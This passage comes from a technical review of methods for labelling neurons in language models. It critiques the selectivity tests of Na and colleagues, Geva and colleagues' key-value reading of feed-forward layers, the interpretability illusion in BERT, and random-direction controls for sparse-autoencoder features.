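The term μ₋ is the unit's mean activation on training sentences that contain none of its three labels. The maximum and minimum are its highest and lowest activations on any training sentence. The term μ₊ is the mean activation on one of four sets of texts:

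- **replicate**: the three labels, each repeated to the average sentence length
- **one instance**: a single copy of each label
- **inclusion**: all training sentences that contain at least one of the labels
- **random**: training sentences drawn at random

A unit's activations might range from 0 to 0.5 on the training sentences, with a mean of 0.05 on those without its labels. Its selectivity would then be 1.1 for a mean of 0.60 on the replicated labels, 0.3 for a mean of 0.20 on single copies, 0.2 for a mean of 0.15 on the sentences that include a label, and 0 for a mean of 0.05 on random sentences. The score can exceed 1 because the replicated texts are not among the training sentences that set the range.

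In all seven datasets, mean selectivity was highest for replicated labels, by a clear margin, and lowest for random sentences, with single copies and inclusion in between. Na and colleagues repeated the comparison with one, five and ten labels per unit, and replicated labels were still highest and random sentences lowest.

The result for replicated labels is close to circular. The program chose the labels because they activated the unit strongly when repeated, and the test then measured that same activation. Even if a unit's responses to the candidates were pure noise, the best three of several hundred would score well above average.

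Random sentences are a weak control too. Most training sentences contain none of a unit's labels, so the mean for a random sample is nearly μ₋ and the selectivity has to be close to zero. A stronger control would repeat words chosen as labels for other units, to separate the effect of the label from that of repetition.

The inclusion condition is the best evidence that the labels mean something, because it uses real sentences and a label's effect has to be detectable despite the words around it. However, the inclusion set contains the top ten sentences from which the program took the labels. These make little difference for a word that occurs in 2,000 sentences, but if all three labels are rare phrases, the set may consist almost entirely of those top sentences, and high selectivity is then guaranteed. Na and colleagues could have avoided this by leaving out the top ten or by using held-out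 text, but they report no such test.

Selectivity is also a poor measure of how completely a label describes a unit. Suppose a unit responds equally to legal terms and to names of fish, but its top ten sentences are all about law. Its labels would be legal terms, and these could score well in all the conditions that use them. The sentences about fish would raise μ₋ only a little, because they would be a tiny fraction of the many sentences it averages over.

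### Could the units be responding to repetition?

Sajjad and colleagues object that the replicated texts are often ungrammatical, so the method may pick up units that respond to repetition itself. The published results give some reason to take this seriously, because replicated labels activated the units more strongly than single copies did. If the activation is a true average over the positions of a text, repeating a word should not raise it much, since "law law law" has three times as many active positions as "law" but also three times as many positions in total.

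Na and colleagues conclude that a unit's activation rises as its concept appears more often in the text. Padding could also explain the rise. If the network fills short inputs with blanks up to a fixed length and the average includes the blanks, a single word will get a low score. Na and colleagues describe *Z* only as "a normalizer", so it is unclear whether the average includes the blanks. Some units may also respond to repeated text, whatever the words are.

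Neurons of this last kind exist in more recent networks. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected from each of four transformer language models 1,000 texts in which the model had begun to repeat itself. They compared each feed-forward neuron's mean activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its mean over the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons were much more active afterwards, and in Google's Gemma-2B the activation of the top four kept rising as the repetition continued.

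Hiraoka and Inui tested whether the neurons contributed to the repetition by setting the neurons' activations to zero from the point where the repetition would have started. This reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25 per cent, and switching off randomly chosen neurons had a smaller effect. Adding 1.0 to the activations during ordinary text made the models repeat themselves more often.

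The procedure of Na and colleagues would mislabel a neuron like this. Every candidate would have a high degree of alignment, so tiny differences would decide the ranking and the neuron would get three arbitrary labels. But Hiraoka and Inui studied transformers, which can compare each token with all the earlier ones. A convolutional unit depends on a limited stretch of text, so in the lower layers it could detect at most the repetition of very short strings. Nobody has shown that the units of the 2019 networks detect repetition.

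The single-copy and inclusion conditions partly answer the objection, because neither relies on repeated text. A unit that responds only to repetition should have a selectivity near zero in both. Average selectivity was clearly above the random level, so repetition cannot explain the results as a whole. But Na and colleagues report only the mean and variance over all the units of a network, so a minority of repetition detectors could go unnoticed. Comparing each unit's selectivity across the conditions would identify them.

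### What "interpretable" means

According to Na and colleagues, more than 90 per cent of the units in every layer and every dataset are interpretable. They count a unit as interpretable if

max aᵤ(*s*) < max aᵤ(*r*)

where the left side covers all training sentences *s* and the right side covers the replicated texts *r* of all the unit's candidates. In other words, at least one repeated candidate has to activate the unit more strongly than any real sentence does. The reasoning is that if a varied sequence of words works better than any single candidate, the unit is not particularly sensitive to that candidate.

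This is easier to satisfy than it may sound. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 at the word "law" and 0 everywhere else. Its mean activation is about 0.17 on a sentence of six equally long words that mentions "law" once, and 1 on "law law law". Replicated text gets a higher average because it doesn't need the articles, verbs and prepositions that real sentences do. A unit would therefore pass by a wide margin even if it responded almost as strongly to "pizza", and so would a unit that responded to repetition.

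The criterion also involves no human judgement, so a unit can be "interpretable" even if nobody can make sense of its labels. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez, by comparison, recognized a pattern by eye in only 16 per cent of their units. The two figures come from different networks and tests, so most of the gap may have nothing to do with how understandable the units are.

Na and colleagues examined some of the units that failed. The top sentences for one unit in the English-to-French network had many commas. They explain that punctuation is hard to detect because the candidate labels are limited to word parts, words and phrases. But another ByteNet unit in the lowest layer has an opening bracket, a closing bracket and a hyphen as its labels, so some punctuation marks must have been candidates. The program certainly cannot propose a pattern spread over the sentence, such as "a list of items separated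 by commas". The top sentences for a second failed unit had no visible pattern, and Na and colleagues suggest that it may be a dead unit, which is not sensitive to anything.

Tone causes a similar difficulty. The labels of one unit in the highest VDCNN layer include "very disappointing" and "absolute worst place". Each label appears in only one of the ten top sentences, but the sentences have a similar tone. Na and colleagues regard this as indirect success because the phrases suggest negativity. A reader can work out the tone from them, but "complaint" would describe the unit better than any phrase the customers wrote. Na and colleagues suggest extending the method to sentence structure, nuance and tone in future work.

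### How the labels change with depth

Na and colleagues compared layers by sorting each unit's three labels into word parts, single words and phrases of two to five words. Word parts and single words were more common in the lowest layers, and phrases were more common in higher ones. The networks' design partly explains this, because a unit that depends on only a few characters cannot respond to a five-word phrase. The pattern is still a useful check on a labeling method, because pointwise mutual information had failed to produce it.

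In the translation networks, the mix of labels changed a lot between the lowest layer and the fifth but very little after that. Na and colleagues suspected that the middle layers already contained enough information for the task, so they retrained ByteNet with different numbers of encoder layers and measured BLEU, a standard score that compares a translation with human reference translations. The score barely changed with more than six encoder layers but fell sharply with fewer than four.

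This is the most interesting use of the labels in the study, because it connects them with something outside the labelling procedure. The labels stopped changing at roughly the depth where additional layers stopped helping. But this is only one match between two curves, neither of which bends sharply. The retraining also tests only the number of layers, so it doesn't show that the units with phrase labels play a particular role in translation.

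Na and colleagues also found that a unit's labels were more alike in higher layers. They measured this by the average distance between the labels' word embeddings, lists of numbers in which words with related meanings lie close together. One of the three embeddings they used, fastText, builds its numbers from character sequences, so "what" and "who" would be close partly because of their spelling. The trend was the same with the other two, GloVe and ConceptNet, which do not have this problem. The higher layers as a whole therefore seem to group words by meaning, whatever the explanation for individual units.

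The grouping was stronger in the classification networks than in the translation networks. Na and colleagues think this is because words with similar meanings usually indicate the same category, so a classifier can treat them alike, whereas a translation network generally has to distinguish them to choose different words in the other language.

### Why some labels are common

Many units share a label, and most words in the corpus do not label any unit. The common labels reflect the data and the task. They include "film", "ship" and "school" in the DBpedia network, "worst", "awful" and "2 stars" in the Yelp network, and "vote", "propose" and "environment" in the Europarl network.

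Na and colleagues tested two explanations. One is that the networks devote more units to frequent words. In the last layer of the AG News network, the correlation between a label's frequency in the training text and the number of units that have it was 0.732. The other is that they devote more units to words that matter for the task. To measure this, Na and colleagues replaced a word with meaningless characters throughout the training data and recorded the change in the network's loss, the quantity that training reduces:

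DEL(*c*) = E[L(*s*, *y*)] − E[L(*s* without *c*, *y*)]

Here L is the loss on sentence *s* with correct answer *y*, and E is the average over the training data. They write that a large positive value marks an important word. But removing an important word raises the loss, which makes the formula as printed negative, so its two terms are presumably in the wrong order. The correlation between this measure and the number of units was 0.492.

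These correlations do not separate the two explanations. A sentence that does not contain the word contributes nothing to the change in loss, so the average depends heavily on how common the word is. If removing a word raises the loss by 0.1 wherever it occurs, and it occurs in 2 per cent of sentences, the average change is 0.002. If removing another word raises the loss by 0.5, but that word occurs in only 0.1 per cent of sentences, the average change is 0.0005. Dividing the average by the word's frequency would give a measure of importance that could be compared fairly with frequency as an explanation.

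The labelling procedure may also account for some of the correlation with frequency. A word becomes a candidate for a unit only if it appears in one of the unit's top ten sentences, so common words become candidates for far more units. Repeating the same set of words for every unit would show whether the networks have more units for frequent words or the program just tests those words more often.

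### Using the parser's categories

Later researchers labeled neurons with the grammatical categories that Na and colleagues had discarded. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied neurons that reappear when the same transformer is retrained from a different random starting point. They compared five versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, over 100 million tokens. In one medium-sized version, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met their threshold for having close counterparts in the others.

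After reading the activations of many of these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Some tests check the token itself, for example whether it contains a digit. Others use spaCy, a language-processing program that marks each word's part of speech, its dependency label and features such as number and tense. For a neuron with activations *v* and a label that is either true (*y* = 1) or false (*y* = 0) of each token, the score is the reduction in variance:

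1 − [ (1 − β) σ²(*v* | *y* = 0) + β σ²(*v* | *y* = 1) ] / σ²(*v*)

where β is the share of tokens for which the label is true and σ² is the variance. The score is 1 if the label fully accounts for the differences in activation and 0 if it accounts for none of them.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on plural nouns, which make up 10 per cent of the tokens, and 0 on everything else. The label "plural noun" scores 1, while "dogs", which is true of 0.1 per cent of the tokens, scores only about 0.009 because it leaves almost all of the neuron's activity unexplained. The degree of alignment, by contrast, would be the same for "dogs", "cats" and every other plural, and Na and colleagues' program would return three of them.

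With these tests, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons throughout the network for negation, plurals and particular verb forms. The scores come from ordinary text and include all the tokens on which a neuron is inactive, so repetition and the choice of top sentences cannot distort them. But Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that tests for topics and other matters of meaning are much harder to write, and that their tests leave many understandable neurons unlabeled.

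In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) gave each component both a category and a list of words. The components were "atoms" rather than neurons. Atoms are learned patterns that add up to the list of numbers a network computes for a token. The team ran a parser called Stanza on 20,000 English sentences and recorded the most frequent dependency label for each atom. One atom's most frequent label was "adjectival modifier", with a share of 92 per cent, and its top words included "technical", "major" and "cool". Another's was "numeric modifier", with a share of 63 per cent, and its top words were numbers such as "400" and "1500".

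Given both the words and the category, readers can check the category more easily and don't have to guess what the words share. But Tehenan and colleagues trained the atoms partly to predict the parser's labels, which accounts for some of the close match. The match shows that grammatical roles can be recovered from the network's numbers, but not that the network would divide them up this way by itself.

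*Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) reports neurons in six language models whose activity follows phrases, whole sentences or both. Here the label is a level of sentence structure, which could not have been among Na and colleagues' candidates. The label contains no words, so two "phrase neurons" have the same label even if one is active on noun phrases and the other on verb phrases.

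## Graduate students label 160 transformer neurons

Human readers can supply a label like "TV shows", which a parser can't, and they don't need tests for topics, which Gurnee and colleagues found hard to write in advance. In a 2020 preprint, published in 2021, Geva and colleagues had graduate students read the top contexts of 160 neurons in a transformer language model. The neurons came from its feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Researchers had studied these layers much less than the self-attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text.

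### Keys, values and activations

Leaving out some constants, the output of a feed-forward layer for a text representation **x** is

FF(**x**) = ReLU(**x** · Kᵀ) · V = Σᵢ ReLU(**x** · **k**ᵢ) **v**ᵢ

K and V are tables of learned weights with one row per neuron. Row **k**ᵢ of K is neuron i's key, and row **v**ᵢ of V is its value. The neuron's activation, ReLU(**x** · **k**ᵢ), is high if the text representation **x** matches the key well, and it determines how much of the value the layer adds to its output.

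Geva and colleagues call a neuron's activation a memory coefficient, so a label for what a key matches is also a label for a neuron. The terms come from neural memories, an older design that compares an input with stored keys and returns a weighted mix of stored values. The weights add up to 1 in that design but can have any total in a feed-forward layer. Other researchers had already noticed that feed-forward layers resemble neural memories, but had not examined what the keys and values of an ordinary transformer contain.

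Geva and colleagues worked out which words a value favours by multiplying it by the table the network uses to turn its final numbers into word scores. In their illustration, one key matches text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value strongly favours "while". Suppose this value has a score of 1.5 for "while" and −0.5 for "dog". If the neuron's activation is 2, it adds 3 to the score of "while" and subtracts 1 from the score of "dog". If its activation is 0, it changes neither score.

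Few neurons fit this picture so neatly. For each neuron, Geva and colleagues compared the value's top-ranked word with the word that actually followed the text that activated the neuron most. These almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and the share of matches reached only 3.5 per cent in the layers above. That is far more than chance would produce with a vocabulary of about 270,000 words, but it is still too low for a neuron's value to be of much use in confirming the label of its key. One reason may be that the lower layers represent words differently from the output, in which case this way of reading values does not work there.

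### What the students read

The network is a 16-layer model that Baevski and Auli (2018) describe in *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling*. They trained it on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words. The model has 247 million parameters, which is small by today's standards, and 4,096 feed-forward neurons per layer.

Geva and colleagues drew ten neurons at random from each layer, so they could not favour neurons that looked interesting, as Kádár and colleagues had. They split the training text into sentences and computed each neuron's activation on every prefix, meaning the text from the start of a sentence up to some word. For each neuron, an expert then read the 25 prefixes with the highest activations and

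1. looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them,
2. described each pattern and marked the prefixes that contained it, and
3. classified each pattern as "shallow", such as a recurring word or n-gram, or "semantic", such as a recurring topic.

Three of the neurons show the range of labels:

| Layer | Label | Two of the top prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ends with "substitutes" (shallow) | Two weeks later, he came off the substitutes; In German service, they were used as substitutes |
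| 6 | military, ends with "base" or "bases" (shallow and semantic) | Bombers flying missions to Rabaul and other Japanese bases; Aircraft from all four carriers attacked the Australian base |
| 16 | TV shows (semantic) | From the original NBC daytime version, archived; The first season set that the episode was included in was as part of the |

The experts found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Depending on the layer, 65 to 80 per cent of the prefixes contained at least one of these patterns. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, where the top prefixes often ended in the same word. Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16, where the prefixes often shared a topic but no obvious wording.

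### The neuron for "press"

Geva and colleagues print all 25 prefixes for one neuron in layer 5, with the expert's marks. The expert found the pattern "ends with the word 'press'" in 21 prefixes and "press/news related" in four. Three fit neither pattern.

The first label is convincing. The 21 prefixes use "press" in different senses, including pushing a button, journalists and a wrestling move, so the neuron seems to respond more to the word than to its meaning. The second label is less reliable. The expert applied it to "Groening told the press" but not to a prefix in which staff members talk to the gaming press, or to "At the post-match press", which almost certainly continues with "conference".

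The expert also seems to have missed a pattern. Eleven of the 25 prefixes contain "game", "gaming", "player" or a close variant, including one of the three that fit neither label. The neuron may respond to games as well as to "press". Alternatively, Wikipedia articles about games may use "press" a lot, because players press buttons and attend press conferences. Comparing the neuron's activation on "press" in articles about games and in other articles would help decide between these explanations.

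### Removing one token

Geva and colleagues also ran a check that didn't depend on anyone's judgement. They took the 50 prefixes that most activated each of 1,600 neurons, 100 from each layer. They then removed the first token, the last token or a random one from each prefix and measured the relative change in the neuron's activation.

Removing the last token affected activation more than removing the first, though it had less effect in the upper layers than in the lower ones. This fits the students' labels. A neuron that detects "substitutes" should lose most of its activation when that word is removed, while a neuron for TV shows can still respond to "season" and "episode" without a final "the".

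The check covers ten times as many neurons as the students labeled, and it changes the text instead of only looking for similarities. The comparison with first and random tokens matters because the top 50 prefixes are the ones that activate a neuron most. Almost any change to them is likely to lower the activation, so the effect of changing the last token means little without a baseline.

However, the test supports only part of the shallow-semantic distinction. It shows that upper-layer neurons depend less on the final token, but not that they depend on a topic. They could be responding to a phrase a few words earlier, or to a grammatical pattern spread over the sentence. The test also doesn't check whether any particular label is right. For the neuron labeled "military, ends with 'base' or 'bases'", a more specific test would replace "bases" with "airfields", and then put "bases" into sentences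 about baseball.

### What whole prefixes reveal

The students could see much more of the text than readers of short word windows. One TV prefix ends with "was as part of the". Those five words alone would suggest a neuron for prepositions, but the season and the episode appear earlier in the prefix. A layer-10 neuron is labeled "a 'part of' relation", and one of its top prefixes is "In June 2012 she was named as one of the team that competed". A five-word window would cut off "one", the word that makes her a member of the team.

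If Geva and colleagues ran the sentences separately, as their description suggests, the students saw all the text the network had received. But Baevski and Auli had trained the network on blocks of at least 512 consecutive tokens, which usually span many sentences, and found that it predicted words better with more preceding text. A neuron that tracks an article's subject across paragraphs could therefore look quite different in isolated sentences.

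Longer contexts also give the reader more chances to find something in common, especially since a pattern had to occur in only three of the 25 prefixes. If a tenth of the corpus is about sport, 25 random prefixes will include at least three about sport 46 per cent of the time. With three such topics, at least one will reach the threshold more than 80 per cent of the time.

### How much the labels establish

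Finding a pattern for every neuron is less impressive than it sounds, because people also find patterns in random text. In a later study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, both annotators saw a pattern in 14 per cent of random sets of ten sentences. Geva and colleagues did not give the students random sets of prefixes for comparison. The coverage of 65 to 80 per cent is stronger evidence, but it combines all of a neuron's patterns. With the average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, patterns that each occur in only three prefixes, without overlapping, would already cover 43 per cent of the 25 prefixes.

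A follow-up study, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), included the missing control, but for values instead of keys. It again sampled ten neurons per layer from the same network. Graduate students looked for patterns in the 30 words that each value promoted most, and a pattern now had to occur in at least four of them. They assigned 55.1 per cent of the words to a pattern, compared with 22.7 per cent for values made of random numbers. The patterns in the random lists were all names, never semantic or syntactic concepts. Students can therefore tell real values from random ones, but they would assign a sizeable share of the words to patterns even if the values were random. The size of that share is unknown for keys.

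"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" prints one set of marks for the "press" neuron and doesn't report how often annotators agreed, so apparently only one expert read each neuron's list. A second reader might have noticed the games. Measuring agreement would be particularly useful for the choice between "shallow" and "semantic", which is not always obvious. For example, the experts classified "ends with a time range" as semantic, although it also describes the form of the text. In the follow-up, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues used "semantic" and "syntactic" instead, with a separate class for names.

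If a neuron has several patterns, it may be polysemantic, one pattern may activate it while the others tend to accompany that pattern, or some of the patterns may be coincidences. Any of these could be true of the "press" neuron. The students' counts are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The 25 prefixes are also a tiny fraction of those that activate each neuron. Geva and colleagues found that a typical prefix activates 10 to 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer, so an average neuron must be active on 10 to 50 per cent of prefixes, or at least ten million in this corpus. A label like "ends with 'press'" may describe the strongest activations very well, but it cannot cover that many prefixes. Nobody tested the label's precision either, although that would only have required a search for all the prefixes that end in "press".

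Reading is also slow. In the follow-up, one list of 30 words took 8.5 minutes on average, and at that rate all 65,536 neurons would take more than 9,000 hours. Geva and colleagues suggested automating the search for patterns.

### Larger and newer networks

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found better evidence for shallow patterns in the lower layers. They studied OPT, a family of models from Meta with up to 66 billion parameters, and looked for neurons that respond to at most five tokens. A neuron counted as a token detector only if it was active on at least 95 per cent of the occurrences of these tokens (high recall) and the tokens accounted for at least 95 per cent of its activations (high precision). The largest model had 5,351 such neurons in the first half of its layers.

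Voita and colleagues also found neurons whose activity depends on position in the text and hardly on the words. They argue that these neurons do not fit the key-value reading, in which keys match textual patterns. A student reading single sentences would probably miss a neuron that is active only from the 500th token onwards.

Larger networks make it harder to choose which neurons to read. Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024), in *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, applied the method to two models of computer code, each with 327,680 feed-forward neurons. They used text searches to find neurons related to a given concept, such as the Python library NumPy. NumPy appeared at least once in the top 50 contexts of 114,020 neurons, over a third of the total, so a few matches can be weak evidence that a neuron is related to a concept. Haider and colleagues read a sample of the neurons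 they had selected and again found mainly keywords in the lower layers and broader concepts in the higher ones. But because they selected the neurons by concept, their sample doesn't show how common such neurons are.

Unlike Geva and colleagues, they also switched off the neurons associated with a concept. The models became much worse at predicting code that used the concept, but not noticeably worse on other code. The top contexts therefore contained some information about what groups of neurons do, even if many individual matches were accidental.

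Many current models no longer have the simple keys of the 2018 network. As *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains, each neuron in these models has two lists of input weights, and its activation is

Swish(**x** · **w**_gate) × (**x** · **w**_in)

where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. No single key determines the activation, and it can be strongly negative if the second product is negative. A list sorted from the top would leave out those cases. The high success rate of 2020 may not carry over either: in a 2025 comparison by Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, one annotator saw no clear pattern in 36 of 50 neurons from a gated model, though the criteria were different.

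The word "memory" is also disputed. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) calls the key-value view "overly simplistic" and argues that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use, not knowledge. The students' labels are compatible with this view, because "ends with 'substitutes'" describes a pattern of words.

In *MemoryLLM*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) object that a key in an ordinary transformer receives a mixture of information from the whole context, and that mining prefixes by hand is laborious. They trained models whose feed-forward layers receive only the current token, without its context. Every neuron's activation can then be computed for every token in the vocabulary, without searching a corpus for top contexts. But this also rules out neurons like the one for TV shows, which can be active on "the" because of the words before it.

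## One BERT neuron with different meanings in different corpora

Kádár, Na, Geva and their colleagues looked for the text that most activated each neuron in a single corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked sentences from four corpora by how strongly they activated the same BERT neurons, and found that a neuron's apparent meaning depended on the corpus. They call this an interpretability illusion because the top sentences from any one corpus look like good evidence for a label.

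### Neuron 221

The team ran 624,712 sentences through BERT without training it further. They treat each position in the 768-number sentence embedding at BERT's marker token as a neuron, so neuron 221 has one activation per sentence.

| Corpus | Sentences | Top sentences of neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Quora Question Pairs (questions from the website Quora) | 164,246 | questions about the meaning of a song |
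| QNLI (Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset) | 58,645 | events, with the date at the start |
| Wikipedia (random sample) | 203,736 | no examples printed |
| Toronto BookCorpus (online novels) | 198,085 | a character takes something out of a pocket, coat or case |

One of the Quora questions is about "Angel" by Eric Clapton. The QNLI sentences are about a football stadium, an RAF pilot and a record contract, and all three begin with "On" and a full date. In the novels, Lara pulls a document out of a briefcase and Pilcher takes a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Bolukbasi and colleagues don't name this last pattern, so the table gives only the obvious description.

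Different patterns in different corpora don't prove that a neuron has several meanings, because a broader label could still cover all three lists. Eight of the nine printed sentences contain at least two names of people, songs, companies or places, and the ninth contains one. A neuron for names might well pick out song questions on Quora and dated events on Wikipedia. This label may be wrong too, because many Wikipedia sentences contain several names and the neuron would have to activate strongly on most of them.

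### Blind annotation with two controls

To find out how common the illusion is, the team gave annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron. Others were the top ten for a random direction, which is a weighted mix of all 768 numbers with random weights. For an embedding **e** and random weights **r**, the activation is

**e** · **r** = e₁r₁ + e₂r₂ + … + e₇₆₈r₇₆₈

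A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The remaining sets contained ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. A pattern could be a topic, a phrase or a feature such as equal length, and it had to fit at least three of the ten sentences.

| Type of set | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Sentences fitting a pattern |
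|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.80 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.05 |

The last column is an average over the sets in which annotators saw a pattern.

The disagreements between annotators matter for studies with a single reader, because individual annotators reported a pattern in 33 per cent of their readings of random sets. The students who labelled transformer neurons for Geva and colleagues had no random sets as a control.

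*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the 2021 paper gives no confidence intervals. The 95 per cent intervals from a standard formula are about 61 to 91 per cent for neurons, 66 to 91 for random directions and 6 to 31 for random sentences. The experiment therefore clearly separates top sentences from random ones but could have missed a moderate difference between neurons and random directions.

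Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. It is unclear how many neurons this average covers, because the published counts add up to 25 sets for neurons, but 25 neurons in four corpora would make 100 sets.

### Why the random directions matter

A pattern in a neuron's top sentences is good evidence that the neuron detects it only if patterns are rarer when nothing detects them. In BERT, the top sentences for random directions showed a pattern just as often as the top sentences for neurons did, even though no component computes a random direction and nothing in training pushed it to have a meaning. The presence of a pattern is therefore almost no evidence that the neuron is special.

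The sentences that activate the neuron most do resemble each other, and the random sentences show that people aren't just seeing patterns in anything. But the resemblance doesn't mean that the neuron detects what the sentences share.

A random direction is very unlikely to match a concept closely, even though networks may store concepts in directions other than single neurons. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any particular concept direction is typically about 1/√768, or 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match.

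A better objection is that the result may not hold for feed-forward neurons. BERT's embedding is a normalized sum of the outputs of several components, whereas a feed-forward neuron of the kind that Geva and colleagues studied has its own ReLU, which can switch it off independently of its neighbours. Training may therefore be more likely to give that neuron a meaning of its own, and a random-direction control might give a different result. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 of BERT and believe the illusion occurs there too, but they did not test feed-forward neurons.

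### Narrow corpora, clusters and annotators

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to three causes. The first is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of the language. The four corpora formed separate clusters in a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, and a linear classifier identified with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from. The sentences furthest along a given direction are therefore in a different region of the embedding space for each corpus.

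This explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. The team attributes the patterns to local clustering, meaning that BERT gives similar sentences similar embeddings. The sentences furthest along any direction, even a random one, are often close neighbours, and neighbours tend to share a topic or a form.

To test this, the team measured the similarity between each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the full embedding space, and then the similarities among the top sentences themselves. If a list of top sentences is just one neighbourhood, the two histograms *h*₁ and *h*₂ should coincide. The locality score measures their overlap:

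L = Σᵢ min(*h*₁(*i*), *h*₂(*i*)) / Σᵢ max(*h*₁(*i*), *h*₂(*i*))

The mean score was 0.026 for directions in which annotators saw a pattern and 0.010 for the others, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). The team concludes that the patterns come primarily from local geometry. "Primarily" is too strong, because 0.026 is very low on a scale that ends at 1. Narrow histogram bins may have lowered all the scores, but even then the comparison shows only that clustering contributes to the patterns.

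A few unusual sentences also appear on many neurons' top-ten lists. The 1 per cent of Quora sentences furthest from the rest fill 48 per cent of the places on these lists. A question about a line in a Dr. Dre song is in the top ten for 56 neurons, and one asking for similar songs is in the top ten for 40. Because song questions are at the top of many other lists, "song meanings" is an even weaker label for neuron 221. However, the illusion persisted when the team removed the most distant 1 per cent, and even 10 per cent, of the sentences.

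The third cause is annotator error. One of the six annotators reported 1.6 patterns per direction, while two others reported fewer than 0.6. They judged different sets, which may explain part of this nearly threefold difference, but probably not all of it.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The team distinguishes three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics:

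- **Global:** moving in a certain direction from anywhere in the embedding space leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
- **Dataset-level:** the same is true, but only within the region that one corpus occupies.
- **Local:** sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

A neuron's label is valid for all text only if the concept it names is global. To look for global concepts, the team sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, divided it into five equal groups and counted how often a given token occurred in each. They repeated this for every neuron and 915 tokens that were common in all four corpora. If the five counts were in random order, they would rise at every step or fall at every step in 2/5! of cases, or 1.7 per cent. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30 per cent of the neuron-token pairs showed such a trend.

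Only 1.9 per cent of the pairs had a steady trend in all four corpora. If the trends in different corpora were unrelated, one in eight of these pairs would run in the same direction everywhere. The actual share is about 84 per cent, which is strong evidence that BERT has some global directions. These directions seem to involve very common tokens more than topics. The quotation mark has a steady trend along 125 neurons, "can" along 120 and "is" along 99.

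Many trends occur in only some corpora, which is the evidence for dataset-level concepts. Some of these trends may be global but hidden by noise, because a token that occurs 100 times has only about 20 occurrences per group, and one count out of order breaks the trend. The locality score and the large number of labels that change between corpora are the evidence for local concepts.

Even a neuron with a global concept may have misleading top sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of a direction that combines ten global concepts. If each of its top ten sentences expresses a different concept, a reader will see no pattern.

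### Automatic labels from the same sentences

Replacing the annotators with a program would address only the third cause. The parse-tree method of Na and colleagues would choose among phrases like "the song" if given the Quora list for neuron 221, and among phrases like "his coat" if given the list from novels. A language model would write more fluent labels, but it would base them on the same sentences.

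Testing the label on held-out text doesn't solve the problem if that text comes from the same corpus. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 may really activate more strongly on those about songs. The label would then pass a test on new Quora questions and still fail on novels.

*Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models* (2024) labels the same kind of neuron automatically. It uses language models to describe the 1 per cent of sentences that most activate a single dimension of BERT's embedding at the marker token. In a corpus the size of the Quora set, that would be about 1,600 sentences instead of ten. A few odd sentences matter less in this larger sample, but the sample still comes from one kind of text.

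### Random controls in generative models

Later researchers have repeated the random-direction control on models that generate text, usually with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each learned direction, called a feature, has its own activation and top contexts, so researchers can label it as they would a neuron.

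*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) compares automatic scores for the labels of learned features, neurons and random directions. The learned features scored far higher overall, but their advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a stricter control on Google's Gemma-2-2B. They randomly set and froze the weights that determine which text activates each feature, and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. GPT-4o-mini labelled each feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most, then used the label to predict which of 100 other passages activated it. Guessing would score 0.5. About 30 per cent of the features with random weights scored above 0.7, while fully trained features averaged 0.90. So random directions in this model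 can have accurate labels, but much less often than learned features do.

The gap nearly vanished in another version, where the autoencoder could learn when each feature is active but had to keep the direction each feature adds close to a random starting point. These features averaged 0.88.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that, in many settings, autoencoder features from Pythia models with random weights had label scores similar to those of features from trained models. The random models' features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens and, unlike the trained models' features, did not become more complex in later layers. A label such as "the word 'press'" can therefore be accurate even if the model has learned nothing, because a random network still responds consistently to a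 word each time it appears.

### Using several corpora

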